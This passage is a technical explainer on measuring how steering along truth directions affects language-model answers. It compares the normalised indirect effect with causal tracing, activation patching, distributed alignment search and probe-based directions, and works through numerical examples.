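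The choice of scale matters less when the answers are less extreme. In the example with averages of −0.60, 0.50 and 0.27, if every statement has the average value for its group, the corresponding logit differences are −1.39, 1.10 and 0.55. The NIE is then 0.78 on the logit scale and 0.79 on the probability scale. In a real dataset, the experimenter would have to calculate d for each statement before averaging, because the average of tanh(d/2) generally differs from tanh(d/2) evaluated at the average d.

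The probability difference is closer to what a user would notice, and no single statement can dominate the average, because each statement's difference lies between −1 and 1. The logit difference can still show a change when the model is almost certain of its answer, so it is better for detecting weak effects. Studies of activation patching often use a ratio of the same form with logit differences, and those scores are not directly comparable with an NIE calculated from probabilities.

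The probability scale has a further complication if the model gives some probability to other tokens. If S is the sum of P(TRUE) and P(FALSE), then

PD = S × tanh(d/2)

Steering can therefore change PD by changing S, without affecting the model's preference between the two answers. Suppose a push damages the model's processing so badly that it continues with an unrelated word, and TRUE and FALSE both have probabilities near zero. PD is then about 0 for every statement. In the example with PD− = −0.60 and PD+ = 0.50, this gives an NIE of 0.60/1.10 = 0.55 from false to true, and 0.50/1.10 = 0.45 from true to false. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the direction moderately affects truth judgements, although the model is no longer judging whether the statements are true.

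A model that still answers TRUE or FALSE but chooses between them at random would also get 0.55 and 0.45. To rule out unrelated words, the experimenter can report S with and without steering. Showing that steering moves the average PD past zero helps rule out random answers, since random answers with no preference for either word would bring it only to zero. In the example, the steered average of 0.27 passes this test. The test is less useful for a model whose averages for the two classes are both positive or both negative.

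### Uncertainty in the ratio

The NIE is a ratio of averages, not an average of per-statement ratios, and the averages come from different sets of statements. The numerator compares the same false statements with and without steering, while the denominator compares false statements with true ones. If the true statements happen to contain easier words, the denominator will be larger and the NIE smaller, even though steering has the same effect on the false statements.

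A small output gap also makes the ratio unstable. Suppose there are 100 true and 100 false statements, and PD has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The average PD for each class then has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.07. With an estimated output gap of 1.10, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 0.96 to 1.24. If steering changes PD by 0.87, the NIE is between 0.70 and 0.91, ignoring uncertainty in the 0.87.

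Now suppose the estimated gap is 0.10 and steering raises PD by 0.079. The NIE is 0.79, as before, but the interval for the gap now runs from −0.04 to 0.24. If the true gap is 0.24, the NIE is 0.33. If it is 0.02, the NIE is almost 4, and if it is negative, so is the NIE. The experimenter therefore learns almost nothing about how much of the normal difference steering reproduces, but could still report that PD rose by 0.079.

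A model has to be reasonably good at the task for the gap to be large enough. Li and colleagues dropped a dataset of verbs because the models did poorly on it, and excluded Gemma-2-27B from one adjective dataset, where its accuracy was only 46 per cent. But accuracy is an imperfect guide to the size of the gap, because a model can classify most statements correctly with little confidence, or give both classes similar probabilities on average despite a few very confident correct answers. Reporting PD+ and PD− avoids this problem and lets readers calculate the range of possible scores.

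The tables of NIEs in all three papers lack confidence intervals. Bajwa and Poesio give intervals for how well their probes detect each behaviour, and Li and colleagues give them for some flip rates. Bajwa and Poesio also report that rerunning their code on the same hardware reproduces the NIEs. This rules out randomness in the computation, but a different sample of transcripts could produce a different NIE.

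One way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which treats the available statements as a stand-in for the wider population. The experimenter draws a sample of the same size from these statements with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, then recalculates PD+, PD−, PD−* and the NIE. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the NIE values gives an approximate confidence interval. The model does not have to run again, because each statement's PD with and without steering is already recorded.

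The bootstrap has to keep related measurements together. When it draws a false statement, it must include both the steered and the unsteered PD for that statement. Examples that share a scenario must also stay together. AI Liar, one of the datasets Bajwa and Poesio used for deception, contains an honest and a deceptive version of each of 27 scenarios, so the bootstrap should draw from the 27 scenarios rather than the 54 individual examples.

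Small samples also make flip rates imprecise. When Li and colleagues steered literal adjective sentences toward "metaphoric" in Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 7 answers (71 per cent) flipped. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for that rate runs from 36 to 92 per cent.

An interval from this procedure applies to one fixed direction, so it does not include the uncertainty from finding that direction in a limited set of training statements. Including that uncertainty would take far more computation, because the experimenter would also have to resample the training statements, recompute the direction each time and run the steered model again.

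### Is it an indirect effect?

Steering only approximates the natural indirect effect, because it shifts the mediator by the same amount for every false statement instead of setting it to the value it would have if that statement were true. The resulting synthetic value may not match the hidden state of any real statement.

The distinction can affect the score. Suppose two false statements lie at −3 and −1 along the direction, and their true versions both lie at 2. The average difference is 4, so steering moves the false statements to 1 and 3. Their average is then 2, which is correct, but neither statement is at 2. If PD were a linear function of position, these errors would cancel in the average PD. If PD is instead tanh of the position, the true versions give an average PD of 0.96 and the steered statements give 0.88.

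Chen and Lin describe a looser definition, the interventional indirect effect, which doesn't require each individual's own counterfactual value. Instead, the mediator takes a random draw from the values it has under the other treatment, among individuals with the same background characteristics. Steering does not quite fit this definition either, because each statement keeps its own deviation from the average, whereas a random draw would replace it. The steered positions will still have the right distribution overall if the positions of true and false statements have the same spread.

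Chen and Lin also use a criterion for whether a measure counts as an indirect effect. The measure should be zero if, for every individual, either the treatment doesn't affect the mediator or the mediator doesn't affect the outcome. The NIE meets the second part because steering can't change the answer if the later layers don't use the direction. It meets the first part if the experimenter calibrates the push on the test statements. If the truth of those statements doesn't affect their position along the direction, the average difference between true and false statements along it is zero, and so is the push.

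The first part can fail when the experimenter calibrates on one dataset and tests on another. For example, a direction might separate true from false statements about cities but not true from false Spanish translations. A push calibrated on cities might still change the model's answers about translations. The NIE would then be above zero, although the direction plays no part in how the model normally distinguishes true translations from false ones.

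The experimenter can check for this by comparing the average positions of true and false test statements along the direction. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified at least 92 per cent of the translation statements correctly, so true and false translations must differ along those probes' directions. But high accuracy does not show that the gap between true and false statements is equally large in each dataset. If the gap is half as large for translations as for cities, a shift equal to the city gap moves a translation's activation by twice the normal gap for translations.

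The formulas for the two steering directions correspond to the two versions of the natural indirect effect. Steering from false to true uses a statement that stays false, like withholding the drug throughout, and steering from true to false uses one that stays true, like giving the drug throughout. In the aspirin example, these versions were 30 and 45 per cent of the total effect. The two steering directions can therefore have different scores even when the intervention on the mediator is perfect, if the mediator's effect depends on whether the statement is actually true.

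The NIE is best understood as a calibrated steering effect that approximates an indirect effect. The approximation is better when the push is about as large as the normal difference for the tested statements and the answer changes roughly in proportion to the push.

### Other measures called NIE

The natural indirect effect, which shares the abbreviation NIE with the normalised indirect effect, is measured in the units of the outcome and becomes a fraction only when divided by the total effect.

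Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the abbreviation a third meaning, "normalized interaction effect", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They also steer models along truth directions, but they measure whether the push affects the probability of a correct ending to a sentence differently from that of a random ending. Their score is the absolute size of this difference, estimated by a regression and divided by the standard deviation of the regression's errors. The calculation doesn't include an output gap, so a score of 1 has no special meaning. Because the score is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether the push worked in the intended direction.

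The two measures are easy to confuse because both papers test mean-difference directions for truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report 0.155 for this kind of direction, pooled over 16 models and three datasets. Marks and Tegmark report 0.77 for steering from false to true in LLaMA-2-13B, using a direction derived from plain city statements. The first number is in standard deviations and the second is a fraction of the output gap, so the lower score is not evidence of a weaker effect.

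## How the measure compares with causal tracing and activation patching

Researchers were changing activations to find out what causes a language model's answers several years before Marks and Tegmark used the NIE. Mostly, they wanted to find which layer, token position or attention head an answer depends on. Their scores often have the same form as an NIE, but they come from different interventions and support different claims.

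### Gender bias and the first mediation experiments

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis to language models. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that", which GPT-2 is much more likely to continue with "she" than with "he". They measured the bias as a ratio, y = P(he) / P(she). In their worked example the two probabilities are 3.1 and 22.4 per cent, so y is about 0.14. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", which raises y to about 13.1. They define the total effect relative to the starting ratio:

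total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

The mediators were single neurons and attention heads. For a neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has when the prompt says "man". Write y₀ for the ratio with "nurse", y₁ for the ratio with "man", and y* for the ratio with "nurse" and the changed neuron. The indirect effect is then

indirect effect = y* / y₀ − 1

This is a natural indirect effect, which Vig and colleagues also shorten to NIE, but a score of 1 only means that the ratio doubled. If changing a neuron raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1, although it had closed only about 1 per cent of the distance to 13.1. To get that percentage, one divides the indirect effect by the total effect:

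(y*/y₀ − 1) / (y₁/y₀ − 1) = (y* − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀)

The right-hand side has the form of the normalised indirect effect, but the starting ratio cancels only for a single prompt. Vig and colleagues averaged the relative effects over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. A prompt with a very small y₀ can dominate such an average. The average total effect for the largest GPT-2 was 225. Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem by averaging before dividing.

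For attention heads, the prompts were sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The treatment changed "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The heads' effects were also largely independent, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11 per cent of the effect of changing them together.

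### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all the hidden states.
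2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the prompt has the same noise, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute an answer from this mixture.

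The two effects are differences in the probability of the correct answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The experimenters repeated the third run for hidden states throughout the network. Apart from states near the end of the prompt, where a strong effect is unsurprising, the largest average indirect effect was 8.7 points, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues report the two averages separately, but dividing one by the other gives a number of the same form as an NIE:

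8.7 / 18.6 ≈ 0.47

Restoring this one hidden state therefore recovered, on average, about 47 per cent of the probability that the noise had removed.

The truth direction from plain city statements scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 0.47 for causal tracing, but this doesn't mean that a single direction has more influence than a whole hidden state. Causal tracing fully restores one hidden state at one layer, while Marks and Tegmark changed hidden states at several layers, but only along one direction. The 0.47 is also the highest value from a search over many states.

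Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention blocks separately. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Patching between two prompts

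Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can use a second prompt with a different answer, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto to choose where to steer. Some researchers also call this causal tracing, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend avoiding the name. Here, causal tracing means only the version with noise.

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted one is "The Colosseum is in". The readout is usually the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To put different prompts on one scale, researchers compute the normalised logit difference:

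(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the logit difference is 5 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum, and 2 for the Colosseum with one patched state, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. A score of 0 means that the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means that it restored the difference to its clean value.

*Reason to Rote* (2025), a paper on how models memorise wrong labels, uses the name "faithfulness" for the same ratio. The ratio becomes the NIE if the clean prompts are true statements, the corrupted prompts are false statements, the experimenter steers the model instead of patching activations, and the readout is a probability difference averaged over each group. A reader therefore can't tell from the formula alone what the experimenter did to the model.

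The main difference is that a patch takes the new activation from a particular partner prompt, while steering adds the same vector to every prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes an intermediate method, which averages an attention head's output over many clean prompts and inserts this average into the run on a corrupted prompt. The clean prompts contain pairs of opposites (Hot → Cold, Big → Small), and the corrupted ones contain mismatched pairs (House → Cold, Eagle → Small).

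Replacing an activation with an average removes whatever in it was specific to the prompt. Steering keeps each statement's deviation from the average, so a statement about "fruta" should still be recognisable as one after steering.

### How the choice of corruption and metric changes the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated several patching experiments with different settings. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the outputs of feed-forward blocks. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found their peak. When they replaced the subject with another one, the peak was barely visible. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. Noise does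 not always exaggerate the effect, since replacement gave the sharper result for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

To see why the methods disagree, Zhang and Nanda looked at sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small has attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the end. On normal sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When noise was added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to it as they normally attend to the right name. Zhang and Nanda then restored the original activations of an earlier group of heads, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name. The normalised logit difference rose to 1.04 with replacement but only to 0.49 with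 noise, probably because the noise had also disturbed the name movers in other ways.

This makes the total effect in causal tracing harder to interpret, because the 18.6 points may include general damage as well as the loss of the subject's identity. The denominator of the NIE is free of this problem because it comes from ordinary true and false statements, but the numerator can be affected if steering produces hidden states that no ordinary text would produce.

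The choice of metric also matters. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and compared this with the sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject.

| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the last token mattered less than the middle tokens. Meng and colleagues, who used probabilities, had emphasised the last token.

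Measuring probabilities can also miss parts of a model that make the right answer less likely. One head in GPT-2 small normally lowers the probability of the correct name. In the corrupted run, that probability averaged only 0.03, so patching the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The measured change of −0.022 was too small to stand out from the other heads, but the effect was clear in the logit difference. An NIE calculated from probabilities has the same weakness, as in Bajwa and Poesio's low-stakes conversations.

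Both papers prefer the logit difference, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so making the answers more random raises the logit difference. An NIE calculated from logits would therefore still be positive for a push that makes the model answer at random.

Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward outputs at several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect from restoring them together was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects, possibly because corrupted information can re-enter between layers when only one is restored. Marks and Tegmark steered layers 8 to 14 together, so their NIE also measures the combined effect of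 the whole block, and dividing it by seven would not give the effect of one layer.

### Patching part of a hidden state

Even a perfect patching score gives little information about which part of a hidden state matters. That part could be a single direction or a complicated pattern across thousands of numbers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which patches only part of the state and uses training to find which part to patch.

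The experimenter starts with a simple algorithm that the network might be following. For the logical operation AND, the algorithm could record whether each input is true in a separate variable and then combine the two variables. DAS rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, each of which is a mixture of neurons. In a run on one input (the base), it replaces the values of some of these coordinates with those from a run on another input (the source). It then rotates the state back and lets the network finish. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the proportion of swaps for which the answers match.

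Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for AND. Its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Taking the first variable from the source should make both inputs true, so the answer should be "true". But copying the neuron h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". The neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers x₁ and x₂. Swapping the recovered x₁ and rotating again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network answers "true". The variable was there all along, but not in any single neuron.

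A larger test used a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 for an algorithm that first checks whether the objects in each pair are equal. A search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and guessing would give about 0.50.

A second test shows that a perfect score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues gave BERT, an earlier language model, pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a part of the hidden state that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, also with an IIA of 1.00. But they could split this part almost perfectly into two smaller parts that stored the identities of the two words. Swapping those identities had the same effect as swapping a judgement about whether one word implies the other.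 A direction with a high NIE could likewise carry information that later layers use to work out whether a statement is true, rather than the judgement itself.

With a single direction, DAS is very close to steering. If θ̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the swap is

h → h + (θ̂ · h_source − θ̂ · h) θ̂

Patching only the component along the direction moves each hidden state to its own source's position along that direction. If the source and base are true and false versions of the same statement, this would follow the definition of the natural indirect effect more closely than shifting every hidden state by the same amount does.

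DAS and the mean-difference method find their directions differently, however. DAS searches for directions that change the answers in the desired way, so a high IIA partly reflects the search. To check how much, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. It could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies to the Alpaca model, also learns how many coordinates to swap. The mean-difference direction comes only from hidden states and labels, so a high NIE can't result from fitting the direction to the model's answers, although an experimenter may still have chosen the layers by their effect on those answers.

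IIA is also stricter than the NIE because its swaps include cases where the answer should stay the same, such as when base and source have the same value for the variable. If a swap changes the answer in those cases, the score falls. The NIE includes only cases where the answer should change, so it does not fall if a push would also change answers that should stay the same.

| Method | What the experimenter changes | Source of the new value | What the effect is divided by | What a high score supports |
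|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis by Vig and colleagues | A neuron or attention head | The same prompt with a different gendered word | The starting bias ratio | Part of the gender effect passes through this component |
| Causal tracing | A hidden state, or outputs of a few blocks | The same prompt without noise | The probability lost to noise | This site has information that helps restore the answer |
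| Patching between prompts | A hidden state or component | A partner prompt | The logit difference between the clean and corrupted prompts | This site has information that distinguishes the two prompts |
| Distributed alignment search | A learned part of a hidden state | A source input | The number of swaps | This part behaves like a variable in the proposed algorithm |
| Normalised indirect effect | The position along one direction, at chosen sites | A fixed vector, calibrated on class averages | The output gap | A push along this direction reproduces much of the normal difference |

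Researchers use tracing and patching to find sites, and the NIE to test a direction at sites they have already chosen. The methods therefore work well in sequence, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. A low NIE at a site with a strong patching effect would suggest that the direction is wrong, not the site.

### Restoring and breaking

All the patching experiments described so far put clean activations into a corrupted run and check whether the right answer comes back. The reverse is to put corrupted activations into a clean run and check whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring back the answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary for keeping it, and the two can give completely different results.

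Suppose a model has a truth signal at two positions, the last word of a statement (A) and the full stop (B). Both signals are on for true statements and off for false ones, and a later component outputs TRUE if either is on. Copying A or B alone from a true statement into the run on a false one changes the answer to TRUE. Copying either one alone from a false statement into the run on a true one doesn't change the answer, because the other signal is still on. An experimenter who ran only the second experiment would conclude that neither position matters.

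If the later component needs both signals, the results are reversed. Breaking either signal changes the answer, but restoring only one does nothing. The relevant information may therefore be exactly where the experimenter put it but have no effect without the other signal. This contradicts the advice in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

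Real models have this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable a name mover head in GPT-2 small, other heads that normally contribute little compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution to the logits. A head that normally adds 1 to the correct logit would then appear to add only 0.3.

Restoring can also give a late component credit for work done by an earlier one. In one of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer then combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" even if the head is still corrupted, because the restored value already includes the information the head copied. Restoring only the head does not bring back "Prize", because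 "Peace" is still missing. Breaking reveals the head, the neuron and both words.

A score of 1 therefore needs a label identifying the test that produced it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that rate other models' answers, also divides by the original difference between the two prompts. But in its breaking mode, a score of 1.0 means that the patch completely removed the preference for the better answer. This is not evidence that the patched component could produce the preference by itself.

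For the NIE, true statements can serve as the clean prompts, so steering from false to true is like restoring, and steering from true to false is like breaking. False statements could equally be the clean prompts, because both kinds are ordinary text. Suppose a model answers TRUE if A or B is on, and FALSE only if both are off. Steering A alone would then have a high NIE toward TRUE and a low one toward FALSE. Steering both A and B would remove this difference, which is one reason to steer a group of hidden states.

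### Localisation and editing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to change a model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, changes one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well at the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they calculated the fraction of the lost probability that each layer restored, like the 0.47 above. They then edited each fact at various layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits at a layer should work better for facts with strong tracing effects there. At layer 6, the usual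 choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the edits from the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. This may be partly because ROME nearly always succeeds: the average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other tasks and editing methods, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most about 3 points. The largest gain came when they edited the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject,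 which is the task most similar to causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions. Tracing can show where the model carries information as it processes a prompt, but an edit at another layer may override that information. They tested only simple facts in two models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the relationship between tracing and editing could differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

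*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that extract it for the answer. Causal tracing mostly selected the extraction parts, because they have a large direct effect on the logits. According to the paper, edits there are less robust because the lookup parts still supply the original fact. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly argues that activation patching identifies where information starts to affect the answer, but that finding the weights that information comes from requires separate evidence.

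*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether the edits change knowledge. After ROME edits GPT-2 XL to give Rome instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada, the model completes the edited sentence as intended. But ROME does much worse on tests that reverse the relation or use a synonym, both in GPT-2 XL and in LLaMA-2-7B. If an edit mostly changes which word follows a particular phrase, its success is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

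This matters for the NIE because steering is also an override. A high NIE shows that later layers respond to a direction at the steered sites, but the model may not normally get its answer from those sites. The risk is probably smaller than with ROME, where the edit is chosen to produce the new answer. Marks and Tegmark instead calibrate the push using the difference between ordinary true and false statements. The patching results provide separate evidence about the sites.

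*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), which tests models on maths problems containing typing errors, also shows that patching can fail for purely technical reasons. In Qwen2.5-14B, a 48-layer model, the experimenters restored one layer at a time on 84 problems that the model could solve without the errors. Recovery ranged from 82.1 per cent at layer 23 to 26.2 per cent at layer 47. Two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed a check called an identity patch, which replaces an activation with an exact copy of itself. This should leave the output unchanged, so any change points to a fault in the patching procedure. The corresponding check for the NIE is to run the steering code with a vector of zeros, which should give a score of exactly 0.

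## Mean-difference directions against trained probes

Two directions can classify the same statements about equally well and still have very different NIEs. Marks and Tegmark found this in LLaMA-2 when they steered along the mean-difference direction and along trained probe directions. The mean difference usually had the higher NIE. But their calibration also shifted activations less along the probe directions, and trained directions have done better in some other models and tasks.

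### Results in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark computed directions from five collections of text:

- statements about cities
- the same statements together with their negations
- comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"
- these comparisons together with "smaller than" versions
- the "likely" dataset of probable and improbable text

The city statements cover cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, with one true and one false statement for each. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. If they had picked from a list of countries with equal probability, a statement ending in a common country such as "China" would usually have been true.

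They found the directions by running the models on these texts without any solved examples, so the prompts contained no request to judge truth. They then steered the models on 354 statements about Spanish words, each preceded by two solved examples, one false and one true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, had already removed words with several reasonable translations.

Each cell in the table gives the NIE for the logistic-regression direction, followed by the NIE for the mean-difference direction.

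| Text used to find the direction | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
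| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

For the directions computed from true and false statements, the mean difference scored higher than logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons. The average scores were 0.72 and 0.24 in the 13B model, and 0.83 and 0.79 in the 70B model. Most of the smaller gap in the 70B model came from steering from false to true, because nearly every score for steering from true to false was close to 1.

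Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels, gave results similar to those of logistic regression. Its scores in the 13B model were 0.31 and 0.73 for cities and negations, and 0.08 and 0.17 for the two kinds of comparison. In the 70B model, they ranged from 0.55 to 1.02.

All three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so differences in accuracy don't explain these results. When Marks and Tegmark added the "smaller than" statements, the probes became more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model the mean difference's NIE for steering from false to true fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark called this surprising and did not explain it.

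The two datasets may partly cancel each other out. In plots of the 13B model's hidden states, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". Averaging two nearly opposite differences gives a short vector, so the intervention is small. In the 70B model, true and false statements separate along a common direction for both datasets, and adding the "smaller than" data hardly changed the NIE (0.67 and 0.66).

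If this is right, the part that cancels must have influenced the 13B model's answers about Spanish words, or losing it would not have lowered the score. But that part can't represent truth, because it points toward the true statements in one dataset and toward the false ones in the other.

### The direction from probable text

The "likely" dataset provides stronger evidence that a direction can change the model's answers without representing truth. One of its 10,000 passages is a question about installing software that breaks off with "I have installed python 3.7 together", where the last token is improbable. Probes trained on such text classify truth poorly overall, but in the 13B model the mean-difference direction from this dataset scored 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false.

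Marks and Tegmark describe this as a surprisingly good baseline, but weaker than the truth directions. Their table only partly supports the claim that it is weaker. In the 13B model, its score of 0.70 is more than twice the highest score for any logistic-regression truth direction in the same column. In the 70B model, the "likely" direction scored 0.68 from false to true, higher than three of the four mean-difference truth directions. It fell clearly behind only from true to false, where it scored 0.27 and all four of those truth directions scored at least 0.89.

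The suggested reason is that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the test statements. If the later layers use a sentence's predictability as a cue for its truth, pushing a false statement toward "probable" should make the model more likely to answer TRUE.

But the correlation can't be the whole explanation. It describes the unsteered statements, so it explains why a probability direction would separate them well, but it doesn't show that the later layers respond to a push along that direction. Marks and Tegmark list the strength of the effect among the questions they could not answer.

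On the plain translations, a high NIE from false to true could come from either a truth direction or a probability direction. The negated translations could help to tell the two apart, because their truth and probability are negatively correlated. A truth direction should still move false statements toward TRUE, but a probability direction has no obvious reason to, because most of the false statements are already the probable ones.

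### Why a probe tilts away from the mean difference

Training adjusts a probe to separate the two classes as cleanly as possible, but other properties of the statements can make them harder to separate. Suppose one number in the hidden state is higher for true statements and also for statements about large cities, while a second number is higher only for statements about large cities. City size then makes the first number a less reliable guide to truth. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels out city size so that the result depends only on truth.

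The weights of this probe are (1, −1), but the mean difference points along (1, 0), because truth has no effect on the second number. The second number is still useful for reading truth from the hidden state. Steering along the probe's direction would lower that number, which doesn't normally happen when a true statement replaces a false one.

More generally, let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix. It records how much each number in the hidden state varies among statements with the same label, and how the numbers vary together. If both classes have a normal distribution with the same Σ, Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction

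w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which statements with the same label differ a lot. If the hidden states vary equally in every direction, Σ⁻¹ changes only the length, and the probe points along the mean difference.

For example, take a hidden state with two independent numbers. Within each class, the first has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 9. Both are 3 higher on average for true statements, so

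Σ = diag(1, 9)

Δμ = (3, 3)

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (3, 1/3)

The probe therefore points along (9, 1) and relies mainly on the first number, which is less noisy. The two class averages are 3.16 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 1.90 along Δμ. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the probe would classify about 94 per cent of statements correctly, and the mean-difference direction about 83 per cent.

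The tilt also depends on how the probe is trained. Im and Li show that when a classifier starts with weights at or near zero, its first training step is close to the mean difference in the ideal case where one fixed vector separates every pair. Later steps can move the weights away from the mean difference, especially with few examples. When a hidden state has more numbers than there are training statements, many directions can separate the training data perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression then moves toward the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Two researchers who both report results for "logistic regression" could therefore have steered along quite different directions.

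### How the tilt shortens the push

Because the calibrated push θ is a projection of Δμ, its length is |Δμ| cos φ, where φ is the angle between the probe's direction and Δμ (below 90 degrees). Only part of this shorter push points along Δμ, and projecting it back gives a second factor of cos φ:

part of θ along Δμ = |θ| cos φ = |Δμ| cos² φ

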